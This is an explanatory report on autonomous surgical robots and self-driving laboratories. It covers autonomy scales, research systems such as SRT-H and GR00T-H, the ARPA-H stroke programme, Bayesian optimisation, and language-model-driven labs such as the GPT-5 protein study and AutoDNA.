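# Fully autonomous surgical robots and research machines: capability, safety, responsibility and long-term risk

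## What does "fully autonomous" mean in an operating room or a laboratory?

Surgical robots are computer-controlled machines that hold or move instruments inside a patient's body. Laboratory robots pipette, incubate and measure samples. R&D World, a trade magazine, traces laboratory automation back to a blood analyser of the 1950s. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives 1993 as the year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot. For most of the time since, such machines followed a person's instructions, movement by movement or step by step. Some now also make part of the decisions. People call these machines "autonomous", a word that covers very different degrees of independence.

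A surgical robot works on one living patient, who is often under anaesthetic and cannot move out of harm's way. A self-driving laboratory combines robotic instruments with software that chooses the next experiment from the results of the last, and it can run with nobody in the room. In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. These experiments are computer programs, so they need no robotic instruments.

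Under teleoperation, a human controls every movement of the robot from a console. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, works this way. Chinzei (2019) notes in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* that it can cancel the surgeon's tremor but does not plan a path. Under supervised autonomy, the machine decides and acts while a human watches and can stop it or take over. Under full autonomy, the machine plans, decides and acts for the whole task without needing a human to approve, watch or rescue it. Rescue is the hardest of these to do without. A robot that could close a wound nine times out of ten, but needed a surgeon standing by for the tenth, would still be under supervision.

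### The six levels

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the autonomy scale that later ones build on. They drew on the levels already used for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues refined the scale by specifying what the surgeon and the robot do at each level.

Level 0 means no autonomy, which in Lee and colleagues' version is a surgeon using non-robotic tools. At level 1, robot assistance, the surgeon continuously controls every movement, while the robot steadies the instrument, filters out tremor or limits where the instrument can go. Lee and colleagues place teleoperated machines such as the da Vinci at this level.

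At level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon starts a task and the robot carries it out. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the surgeon indicates the line of the stitches and the robot sews them. The AquaBeam, which is in clinical use, removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map the surgeon sets beforehand.

A machine reaches Level 3, conditional autonomy, when it works out a plan for the particular patient. The TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacement, uses scans to compute how to shape the bone. The surgeon approves the plan, then watches while the robot mills the bone. Lee and colleagues found two other cleared machines at this level, one for prostate biopsy and one for harvesting hair follicles for transplant.

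At level 4, high autonomy, the robot also chooses the plan. The surgeon approves the plan and supervises, but the robot must be able to finish the operation even if the surgeon never steps in. It may signal for help when its uncertainty passes a safe limit. Yang and colleagues compare a robot at this level to a resident, a surgeon in training who operates under a senior colleague. Lee and colleagues found no cleared machine that met the definition of level 4.

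A level 5 robot would perform a whole operation and handle every complication without needing approval. In 2017 Yang and colleagues placed such a machine "in the realm of science fiction". *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports no device in clinical use at level 4 or 5, but that finding comes from a count by Lee and colleagues that ends in December 2023. The 2026 review itself covers 220 studies from a search that ran to March 2026. In none of them did a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) operate autonomously on a living human.

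The levels also differ in whether the surgeon or the machine must detect adverse events. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, point out that at level 2 the surgeon must recognise and deal with them. From level 3 upwards, the machine must recognise them and either resolve them or hand control back, so its reaction time affects safety. They call level 3 "supervised autonomy", a narrower use of the phrase than the general one above.

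### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide standards for electrical equipment, has a different way of describing autonomy. Its 2017 technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1) divides the work of a medical machine into four functions: monitoring the patient and the equipment, generating possible courses of action, selecting one, and executing it. The description then specifies whether a human, the machine, or both together perform each function.

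A profile gives more information about a device's autonomy than a single level does. Autonomy is also not limited to robots, and the worked examples in the IEC document include an automated defibrillator and a radiotherapy machine as well as a robot for reshaping bone. The IEC's working group defined "autonomous" as having full autonomy, but recommended using the word with care because people apply it to any high degree of autonomy without specifying how high. It advised against using "automatic" for degrees of autonomy at all.

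The document is non-binding guidance that offers three methods of grading autonomy (descriptive, binary and weighted). Chinzei, who led the project to write the first safety standard for surgical robots, notes that it gives no way to convert a grade from one method to another. In his view, its most important message is that risk does not necessarily rise or fall with the degree of autonomy.

A single function, such as selection, can be split between the surgeon and the robot. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes an assistant that generates motion goals, monitors the tissue and executes small manoeuvres, while the surgeon can override it at any time. The surgeon chooses the task, and the system chooses only among low-level movements within limits approved in advance. The design deliberately aims for levels 2 to 3 and no higher.

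### One kind of cut, three different grades

Gradings of robots that cut bone according to a plan vary widely. Lee and colleagues put such a machine at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, a position paper from a French surgical initiative, put robotic bone milling at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts dental robots that drill the jaw to a preoperative plan at level 2. By the FDA's reasoning, a bone-milling robot has no autonomy, because every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The FDA has therefore preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015.

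Gumbs and colleagues also assign level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They describe pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which sense, decide and act for years with no clinician present, as "level 5 in all but name". They conclude that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous.

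These authors agree about what the machines do but disagree about whether following a plan that a surgeon approved counts as deciding. Gumbs and colleagues grade autonomy by who or what changes the tissue. They grant that the autonomy in their examples is programmed rather than learned, but they count it because the machine performs the step instead of the surgeon's hand. Lee and colleagues grade by who or what makes the plan. Under their rule, a robot that runs on parameters from the surgeon stays at level 2 however much tissue it removes, and it reaches level 3 only if it produces its own plan for that patient. The eye lasers would therefore be at level 2.

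The boundary between levels 3 and 4 has also moved. Yang and colleagues put a machine that selects one strategy and waits for a human to approve it at level 3. Lee and colleagues put it at level 4, provided that the robot could also finish unaided. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0, as does *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, while Lee and colleagues and Gumbs and colleagues put it at level 1. So when most cleared robots are described as "at level 1", that includes many that make no decisions.

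Lee and colleagues have the better argument on the narrow question of the approved plan. A scale of autonomy is meant to show how much judgement has passed from people to machines, and a surgeon who inspected the cutting path before the first cut has already exercised that judgement. If execution alone were enough for level 4, much ordinary factory machinery would qualify. The distinction will matter more as robots stop following fixed paths. *ArthroCut* (2026) presents a learned system for knee replacement that produces its cutting motions from several streams of data and adapts them during the operation, so a surgeon who approves the start has not seen every cut that will follow.

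The pacemaker is a harder case for Lee and colleagues' position because it does act alone. But it has one narrow job, and Level 5 on their scale means performing a whole surgical procedure under all adverse conditions. A single number mixes independence with difficulty, so Nagy and Haidegger rate the two separately. Alongside the level of autonomy, they score the task, from moving rings between pegs in a training exercise to stopping acute bleeding, and the surroundings, from a plastic training model to a living body that moves and changes shape under the instrument. A robot's high level of autonomy on the peg exercise is little evidence that it could stop bleeding on its own.

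### The laboratory scale

For laboratories, R&D World describes a framework from the journal *SLAS Technology* that was developed with synthetic biology in mind, where researchers engineer organisms through hundreds of rounds of designing, building, testing and learning. The framework has two dimensions. The first is the kind of scientific work: method (the practical procedure), analysis (making sense of the data) and hypothesis (the idea under test). The second is the degree of automation. Under assistance, a person operates a tool that extends what they can do. Under partial automation, the machine handles separate tasks or sequences and people step in between them. Under complete automation, the machine runs the work and people supervise or validate.

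A laboratory need not climb in order. It may automate its analysis completely and still leave hypotheses to scientists with a little software help.

The framework's "complete" automation is, in surgical terms, a form of supervised autonomy. The framework rejects fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable and calls for a human checkpoint at every transition in the cycle, with final human authority over hypotheses.

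### Grading two machines

The four IEC functions were written for medical equipment, but they fit a laboratory well enough for a comparison. The table compares the TSolution One with an overnight run like the imaginary one in R&D World, where robots work in a biology laboratory at 2 a.m. with no researcher present. The magazine says the building blocks for this exist.

| Function | Bone-milling robot | Overnight laboratory run |
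|---|---|---|
| Generate | Machine: software computes a cutting plan from the patient's scans | Machine: software works out the next round of experiments |
| Select | Human: the surgeon approves the plan | Machine during the night; human in the morning, when the system only suggests what to do next |
| Execute | Machine: the robot mills the bone | Machine: robots pipette, incubate and run assays |
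| Monitor | Mainly human: the surgeon watches the screen and the cutting tool | Machine: software reads the results, and people check them afterwards |

The bone mill is rated level 3 because of the first row. Given the last row, that rating seems too high by Nagy and Haidegger's test, since the surgeon watches for trouble. The mill operates under supervised autonomy, with a plan fixed in advance.

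On the laboratory grid, the overnight run is completely automated in method and analysis and partially automated in hypothesis. It comes close to full autonomy if the task is only the night's work, because nobody approves the individual rounds or is there to watch or intervene. The investigation as a whole is far from fully autonomous, since people chose the goal beforehand and will judge the findings afterward.

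Nearly any surgical machine can be called "fully autonomous" if its task is defined narrowly enough. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* makes the related point that autonomy is rarely an all-or-none property of an entire procedure. According to *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, robots have completed supervised soft-tissue tasks under controlled conditions, but this does not establish that a robot can manage an operation or a patient. The review calls for each automated function to come with a statement of what conditions it requires, how it can fail, how control will be handed back and who is accountable for supervising it.

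The four functions also apply to AI systems that do research on AI, although neither the surgical levels nor the laboratory grid was made for them. Such a system might generate ideas for changing a model, select one, execute it by writing and running the training code, and monitor the outcome by reading test scores. As in surgery, a claim that the system did the research "autonomously" means little unless the reader knows which of the four functions it performed and who chose the research question.

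## What can surgical robots do without a surgeon's hands?

Most surgical robots in hospitals do nothing unless a surgeon is moving the controls. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and found 49 robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, either for the first time or with new capabilities. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

The level 2 machines automate narrow tasks. Besides the AquaBeam water jet, the others are the Senhance, which can steer the camera during keyhole surgery; the CorPath GRX, which has programmed movements for guiding instruments through blood vessels; and the TMINI, a hand-held tool for knee surgery that compensates for the surgeon's hand movements. The newest level 3 machine, the bone-milling TSolution One, dates from 2015, and the FDA cleared no new robot at that level in the following eight years. Bone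 suits such a machine because it is rigid, so a plan computed from a scan still fits when the cutting starts.

Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement. Nineteen of the robots, including all three at level 3, had clinical test data.

More recent descriptions of the market are similar but give no new count. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, write that surgical robots still depend almost entirely on teleoperation. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, also from 2026, puts most commercial systems at level 0, where some scales place teleoperation. The AquaBeam removes soft tissue by itself once a surgeon has set the plan, but that is its only task. Robots that clip, cut or sew soft tissue on their own with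 ordinary surgical instruments are still research systems. Their developers test them on artificial models, organs from dead animals and occasionally live animals.

### STAR and the fixed plan

In 2022 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, stitched together two ends of small bowel in a live pig through keyhole incisions while a surgeon supervised. STAR had a purpose-built suturing tool and an endoscope (a camera that looks inside the body) that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light. The light made visible the markers that people had placed on the tissue, and software used the markers and the 3D surface to work out where each stitch should go.

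STAR showed that a machine could sew living soft tissue, but it needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a rigid surgical plan, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Krieger compared this approach to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

### How SRT-H works

The group's next major system learned from examples instead. In *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, July 2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a research version of the da Vinci to perform one stage of gallbladder removal. Before the gallbladder can come out, the surgeon or robot must close and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, then does the same to the second. The researchers count 17 tasks because they include the instrument's return to a home position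 after every clip and cut.

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce actions recorded from human demonstrations. For *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants, who were not clinicians but had trained with a surgical resident, teleoperated the robot on pig gallbladders removed from the body (ex vivo). The system recorded the endoscope's view, the views from small cameras on the instruments and the position of each robot arm, 30 times a second. To get many examples from each organ, the assistants repeated the clipping with clips that did not latch and the cutting with scissors they did not close. They clipped and cut for real only on the last repetition. This produced more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders, about 20 hours in all.

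In some of the demonstrations, the assistants deliberately put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the gallbladder after a missed grasp, and then recorded how to recover. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations has no examples of how to correct itself when it goes off course.

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns what the sensors register into the next movement. SRT-H has two, and the first communicates with the second in short English instructions. Every three seconds the high-level policy takes the five latest endoscope images and produces three outputs:

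- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me";
- a correction flag, which is either true or false.

The low-level policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false and the corrective instruction if the flag is true. It combines that instruction with the current camera images and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement for both arms. The robot carries out part of that movement, and then the low-level policy generates new movements from fresh images.

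The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes when it should clip only one. When this happens, the correction flag turns true and a corrective instruction moves the instrument. Once the position looks right, the flag turns false and the clipping resumes. Because the instructions are in language, a person can also interrupt and give a spoken correction in the same form.

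### What SRT-H did, and what people did for it

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the work, reports that the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time and picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. The last figure is low for a system that completed every operation. Wrong corrections probably didn't cause failures because each lasted only a few seconds before the policy reassessed the scene, and none did irreversible damage.

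In a preliminary comparison on the same tissues, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance than an expert surgeon did, but it was nearly 41% slower.

The researchers also tested four altered versions of the system: one without corrective instructions, one without cameras on the instruments, one without online fine-tuning of the high-level policy, and one with a single policy instead of two. They compared success, duration and recovery from errors, and concluded that the two-policy design made the robot better at recovering.

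Kim and colleagues describe the robot as "operating fully autonomously without human intervention". During the runs, however, it paused so that people could load new clips and swap the clip applier for the scissors, which is normally a nurse's job. People had also done a good deal beforehand. Hansen and colleagues report that in the training recordings, someone first dissected the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible. A third, stationary robot arm then held the gallbladder almost upright, a rack supported the organ from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking.

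The dissection matters most, because it lets the surgeon identify each tube before cutting anything. SRT-H took over after the dissection. It executed the movements, checked for its own errors and selected the next task from a sequence that people had fixed in advance. "Step-level autonomy", a term also used in the paper, describes this more accurately. A later section discusses how much eight successes can prove about safety.

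### Suturing is harder

Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SutureBot* that clipping and cutting take less dexterity than sewing. A robot that sews has to pick up a curved needle, pass it from one gripper to the other, drive it through both sides of a wound, pull the thread through and tie a knot. The team recorded 1,890 demonstrations on an artificial suture pad, including 454 recoveries from mistakes, and released them as a benchmark that other groups can use to compare their systems.

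In one suturing system, a person marks on a screen where the needle should enter and leave. To measure accuracy, the team drew the target points in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, kept that light off while the robot worked, and measured how far each stitch had missed. With the on-screen marks, a small model called ACT missed the entry point by 1.3 mm on average, compared with 3.2 mm without them. It drove the needle through in nine of ten attempts and pulled it clear in seven. A person reset the scene after each failed task before the next one began.

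Nelson and colleagues ran the same benchmark without that help, so each attempt ended at the first failure. Their model, GR00T-H, is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They trained it on Open-H, a collection of 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions. GR00T-H completed the needle pickup and handover in all 20 attempts and got the needle through the wound in 12. It finished the knot in 5, even though it was working on a pad that did not bleed or move. Three other models, including ACT, finished none of their 20 attempts.

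The team then tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing a complete suture into 29 steps and trying each one ten times. The average success rate was 64%. Needle pickup and all three knot-tying steps succeeded every time. Opening the wound succeeded four times in ten, and the two thread-cutting steps succeeded two and three times.

An average of 64% per step sounds better than it is. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole sequence is the product of the separate chances:

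P(all 29 steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₉

With 95% success on every step, a robot would finish 23% of its sutures, and with 99% it would finish 75%. The ten lowest success rates that Nelson and colleagues list alone multiply to about 0.0002, or one complete suture in more than 4,000 attempts. That number is imprecise because each step was tried only ten times. A robot that can retry a failed step will also do better than the formula predicts, which is why the SRT-H team put so much effort into recovery. But a robot can recover from a missed grasp much more easily than from a cut in the wrong place.

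### Live animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy in living animals in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, a preprint from September. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations during appendix removals on four live rabbits. Two general-purpose robot arms then operated on four other rabbits, cutting the tissue with an electric current, and completed the operation in three of them.

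A surgeon supervised throughout and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but it stopped working with the endoscope they used in the trials. The change of endoscope is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The current could flow only after the system passed five checks, including a switch the operator controlled. Yee and colleagues state that they do not claim full autonomy.

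The team also compared 31 designs in a physics simulator before using one on animals. Designs that reproduced the recorded movements more accurately tended to behave less safely once they were in control, so accuracy of imitation was the wrong basis for choosing among them.

Other researchers have built robots that assist while a surgeon operates. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) describes a robot that holds the bowel. The surgeon points to a spot with an instrument. The robot grasps the tissue there, waits until the surgeon has taken hold of the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and keeps it under tension. The robot's model has a separate component for each of these phases and a classifier that estimates the current phase.

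After training on 120 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen, compared with 10 of 20 for the same model without the separate components. Two larger general-purpose models never completed the task, and one of them made movements that the researchers call erratic and dangerous. Without further training, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel removed from the animal. The team also tested it in live pigs but published no success rate. According to Yee and colleagues, an earlier group had used a policy trained in simulation for three assistive jobs in a live animal: pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips.

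Robots cannot yet reliably do even the job of guiding the camera. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), from October, tested a robot that moves the endoscope on request inside an artificial model. The robot stopped, focused on a target and zoomed out to an overview in all ten attempts at each task, but it followed the tip of an instrument in eight of ten and levelled the horizon in only five. Following the tip took it 35 seconds on average, compared with 13 for a human expert. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) reports that the same general approach is feasible for another assistant's task, following the surgeon's thread during stitching.

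A bolder claim is that Toumai, a surgical robot from the Chinese company MicroPort, operated autonomously on a live pig in December 2025. Yee and colleagues, writing nine months later, do not mention it in their account of earlier work on live animals. The claim should carry little weight without a published account of how many animals were involved, who chose each step and how often a surgeon took over.

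### The humanoid that a surgeon was steering

In July 2026, news outlets reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from two live pigs, which ABC7 Los Angeles described as a first (*'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries*, 2026). The study, by engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego, appeared in *Nature* on 8 July. Human surgeons controlled the robot remotely, so the operations were teleoperated rather than autonomous (Shi, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, 2026).

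The experiment was about the cost and size of the machine. The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First* describes robots about five feet tall that weighed about 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 pounds for some conventional systems. The robots held standard keyhole instruments through custom adapters, and the surgeon worked from a console with hand controllers, a headset and a foot pedal. In bench tests, the instrument strayed by an average of 1.30 mm from a straight line and 10.40 mm from a circle. Control delays, overheating and repeated recalibration interrupted the operations.

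SRT-H and the humanoids both worked on pig gallbladders, but only SRT-H made its own decisions. It did so during one stage of the operation, on organs removed from the animals. The humanoids completed whole operations on living pigs, with a surgeon making every decision.

### Bleeding, smoke, movement and unusual anatomy

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H cannot detect or respond to torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. Nobody knows how it would perform on live tissue, which bleeds, shifts and varies in stiffness.

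Bleeding is difficult partly because blood hides its own source. A surgeon has to clear the view, find the source and stop the bleeding quickly, because the situation worsens with any delay. The SRT-H team tested their robot with red dye on the tissue, and it still performed well even though that appearance was not in its training data. However, dye does not keep welling up, and the robot did not have to stop it. Imitation learning also requires recordings of people dealing with bleeding, which are hard to collect because serious bleeding is uncommon and no one can cause it in patients for practice.

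Instruments that cut or seal tissue with heat or electric current produce smoke, which clouds the camera. Surgeons can stop and wait for the view to clear. A policy that works from images alone, like the one Mazza and colleagues built, would need to detect when smoke blocks its view and stop too. SRT-H cut with scissors, so it did not have this problem.

Movement is a problem because it makes a robot's plan out of date. Breathing shifts the organs, and soft tissue changes shape whenever an instrument touches it. SRT-H handles small changes by planning only about two seconds ahead, but in the training setup a robot arm and a rack also held the organ in place. Simulation would be an easy way to practise on moving tissue if simulated tissue behaved like real tissue. Yee and colleagues consider the transfer from simulated to real soft tissue still unreliable, and used their simulator only to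 compare designs. This is a reason for caution about results such as those in *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where first training the model on surgical video raised average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%.

Anatomy also varies between patients. Hansen and colleagues left out about 10% of their pig tissues because the artery crossed the duct or branched in an unusual way. A hospital could try to screen out such patients too, but a surgeon may discover an unusual artery only after the operation has begun. The robot would then have to detect that its training didn't cover the case, and someone would have to be ready to take over.

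Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, tried to widen that experience. They used 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and 700 clips of surgical video to teach their robot to cut the tube. The hardest test used real organs in which the duct and artery were swapped or not fully dissected. Adding the video substantially improved results on real tissue and in unfamiliar settings.

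Video does not record how the instruments moved, so the team had to estimate the movements from the images, with average position errors of 6.3 mm for one instrument and 9.5 mm for the other. Hospital robots record the exact movements, but regulations and manufacturers often keep researchers from collecting that data. The data shortage is therefore partly due to restricted access and could ease without any technical advance.

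### The American stroke programme

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to Autonomous Interventions and Robotics, a programme that aims to have robots perform whole operations autonomously. Its main target is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and removes the clot that is causing a stroke.

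The case for the programme is that too few patients get this treatment. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only about 40,000 (12%) of the 335,000 Americans eligible each year receive it. More than half of the population lives over an hour from a hospital that can perform it, and the agency estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability.

Four teams are building robots for the procedure. Siemens Healthineers is combining X-ray imaging with navigation software trained partly by reinforcement learning. Philips is using imitation learning with a steerable, fluid-driven catheter. Magnendo will steer a wire through the vessels with a magnet outside the body. The University of California San Diego is developing a soft robot that extends itself through the vessels. A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will provide a virtual testbed for all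 four. Other groups at Stanford and Berkeley are working on microbots, tiny devices that travel inside the body to break up clots, take tissue samples or relieve pressure in the brain.

The access argument requires more autonomy than anything described so far in this section. If a stroke specialist had to supervise each robot over a video link, patients would not have to travel, but the number of treatments would still depend on the number of specialists. To overcome the shortage, the robot would have to work in a hospital where nobody could finish the procedure by hand, so it would have to handle emergencies itself.

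ARPA-H requires the teams to demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model within 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers within 60 months. A team can therefore meet the final target without having treated a living patient.

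## What can laboratories do without scientists?

A surgical robot that fails one time in ten can injure one patient in ten. In most laboratories, a robot that spoils one sample in ten only wastes some chemicals, and its software can learn from the failures as well as the successes. A self-driving laboratory can therefore run thousands of experiments even if most of them turn out badly. (A later section deals with laboratories where a mistake could be dangerous.)

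### How the software chooses an experiment

Suppose that a self-driving laboratory has to find the mixture of chemicals that yields the most of some protein. People first decide what the machine may vary, such as the temperature and the amount of each ingredient, and which number it should try to raise. The laboratory then repeats a loop:

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the yield of each untried mixture and estimates how far off each prediction could be.
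2. A rule uses the predictions and their uncertainties to pick the next mixture.
3. Robots make the mixture.
4. Instruments measure the yield.
5. The software adds the result to its data and refits the model.

The usual name for this method is Bayesian optimisation. One simple rule scores each candidate by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

score = predicted yield + k × uncertainty

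The number k determines how strongly the rule favours mixtures that the model cannot predict well. With invented figures and k = 2, three candidates might look like this:

| Mixture | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 74 |
| B | 65 | 10 | 85 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 70 |

Mixture A has the highest predicted yield, but the rule picks B. The laboratory has already tested mixtures much like A, so making it would probably give about 70 and add little information. B could plausibly yield anything from 45 to 85. If B yields 80, it is probably better than A, and the refitted model will also predict higher yields for mixtures similar to B. If B yields only 55, its uncertainty shrinks to perhaps 2 and its score falls to 59. The rule then picks A, one experiment later than if it had gone by predicted yield alone.

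With k = 0, the rule would always pick the mixture with the best predicted result and might never try B. With k above 5, it would pick C, which is probably poor but has the most uncertain prediction. Somebody has to choose k, and the right choice depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run.

The method can save a great deal of work. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 review, describes a project in which a company's software remotely controlled robots in a government laboratory. The project optimised a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations.

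### What language models added

The loop above starts only after someone has written the procedure, programmed the instruments and listed the variables. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* that the need for this preparation limited earlier systems to tasks with one objective and a simple workflow, such as chemical synthesis. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and code, can do some of the preparation by searching published papers for a method, writing a protocol and turning it into commands for instruments.

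An early example was Coscientist, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in *Nature* in December 2023. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coscientist used the language model GPT-4 to break a chemical synthesis into steps, look up the documentation for the equipment and send it commands.

A protocol can read well and still be impossible for a robot to carry out. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, ProtoPilot, on 294 tasks derived from 98 trusted protocols. They graded the results against experts' criteria, but also checked whether the instructions were valid for the devices and ran real experiments. In those experiments, ProtoPilot revised its procedures after feedback, and DNA sequencing confirmed some of the products.

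### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model, GPT-5, to choose experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The reaction combines the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate) with salts, energy sources, building blocks and DNA that encodes the protein. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set GPT-5 the goal of lowering the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

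GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. Software rejected any plate design that the equipment could not make, such as one that called for an out-of-stock reagent. Robots in Boston then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and the data went back to GPT-5. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model took about an hour per cycle to analyse results and propose new experiments.

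After six rounds in six months, the cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published one at $698, and the yield per litre was 27% higher. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates for the six rounds. They also give an overall total of 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, the figure used in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

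The headline cost comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The earlier record also came from tubes, so the comparison is reasonable. But protein synthesis needs oxygen, and tubes let in more of it than the robots' plates do. In the plates, the cheapest recipe made 0.29 grams of protein per litre, barely more than the earlier record of roughly 0.25 grams. Another recipe made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and cost $430 per gram in tubes, which arguably makes it the better result for an automated laboratory.

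Ginkgo's staff did much more than load the machines. They wrote every protocol that the robots followed. When GPT-5's early notes recorded very different yields from identical mixtures, staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought many of the extra reagents that GPT-5 proposed.

The largest complication is that several things changed at once before the fourth round. Staff changed the DNA template, improved the preparation of the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the record recipe. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against crediting AI with all of the gains.

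Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 did more than copy the record recipe. Before it had access to the paper, it proposed several of the ingredients that made that recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. But Smith and colleagues compared its recipes with a published one, not with what ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have found using the same robots. The study therefore shows that a language model can do this job, but not that it does it better than Bayesian optimisation.

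Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. However, these designs had already passed the software check, which people wrote. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some would fail, so the check was an important part of the system's reliability.

The recipes may not suit other proteins. The team tried one recipe on twelve other proteins and detected nine, but it had made only six in large enough amounts to see by a standard laboratory method.

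### Systems that write their own procedures

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes the procedure and the code for the instruments, both of which Ginkgo's staff wrote by hand. *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026, according to Nakamura (2026) in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. Wu and colleagues described an earlier version in a July 2025 preprint.

In the preprint's design, a user types a request in ordinary language, and six language-model agents divide the work. One plans the experiment, one searches the literature, one suggests why a result was poor, and one tracks reagents. The other two write the code and run it on the instruments.

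The system depends on a simplified description of every instrument. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, is described by two commands, one to set the temperature and one to start. When Wu and colleagues removed these descriptions, the coding agent produced only an outline that no machine could run. With them, it wrote working code for a genetic test and added an unrequested step to close the tube lids during heating. It also noticed that it had left out a transfer step, without which the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

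Unlike the Bayesian loop, AutoDNA does not need a list of variables in advance. In one experiment it had to improve a method for building DNA one letter at a time. The agents compared two washing solutions and kept the better one. They then added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and several other ingredients, which brought the yield above 98%. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell and they stopped. In a test on an eight-letter strand, the average yield per letter was 97.7%, comparable to what human scientists had achieved.

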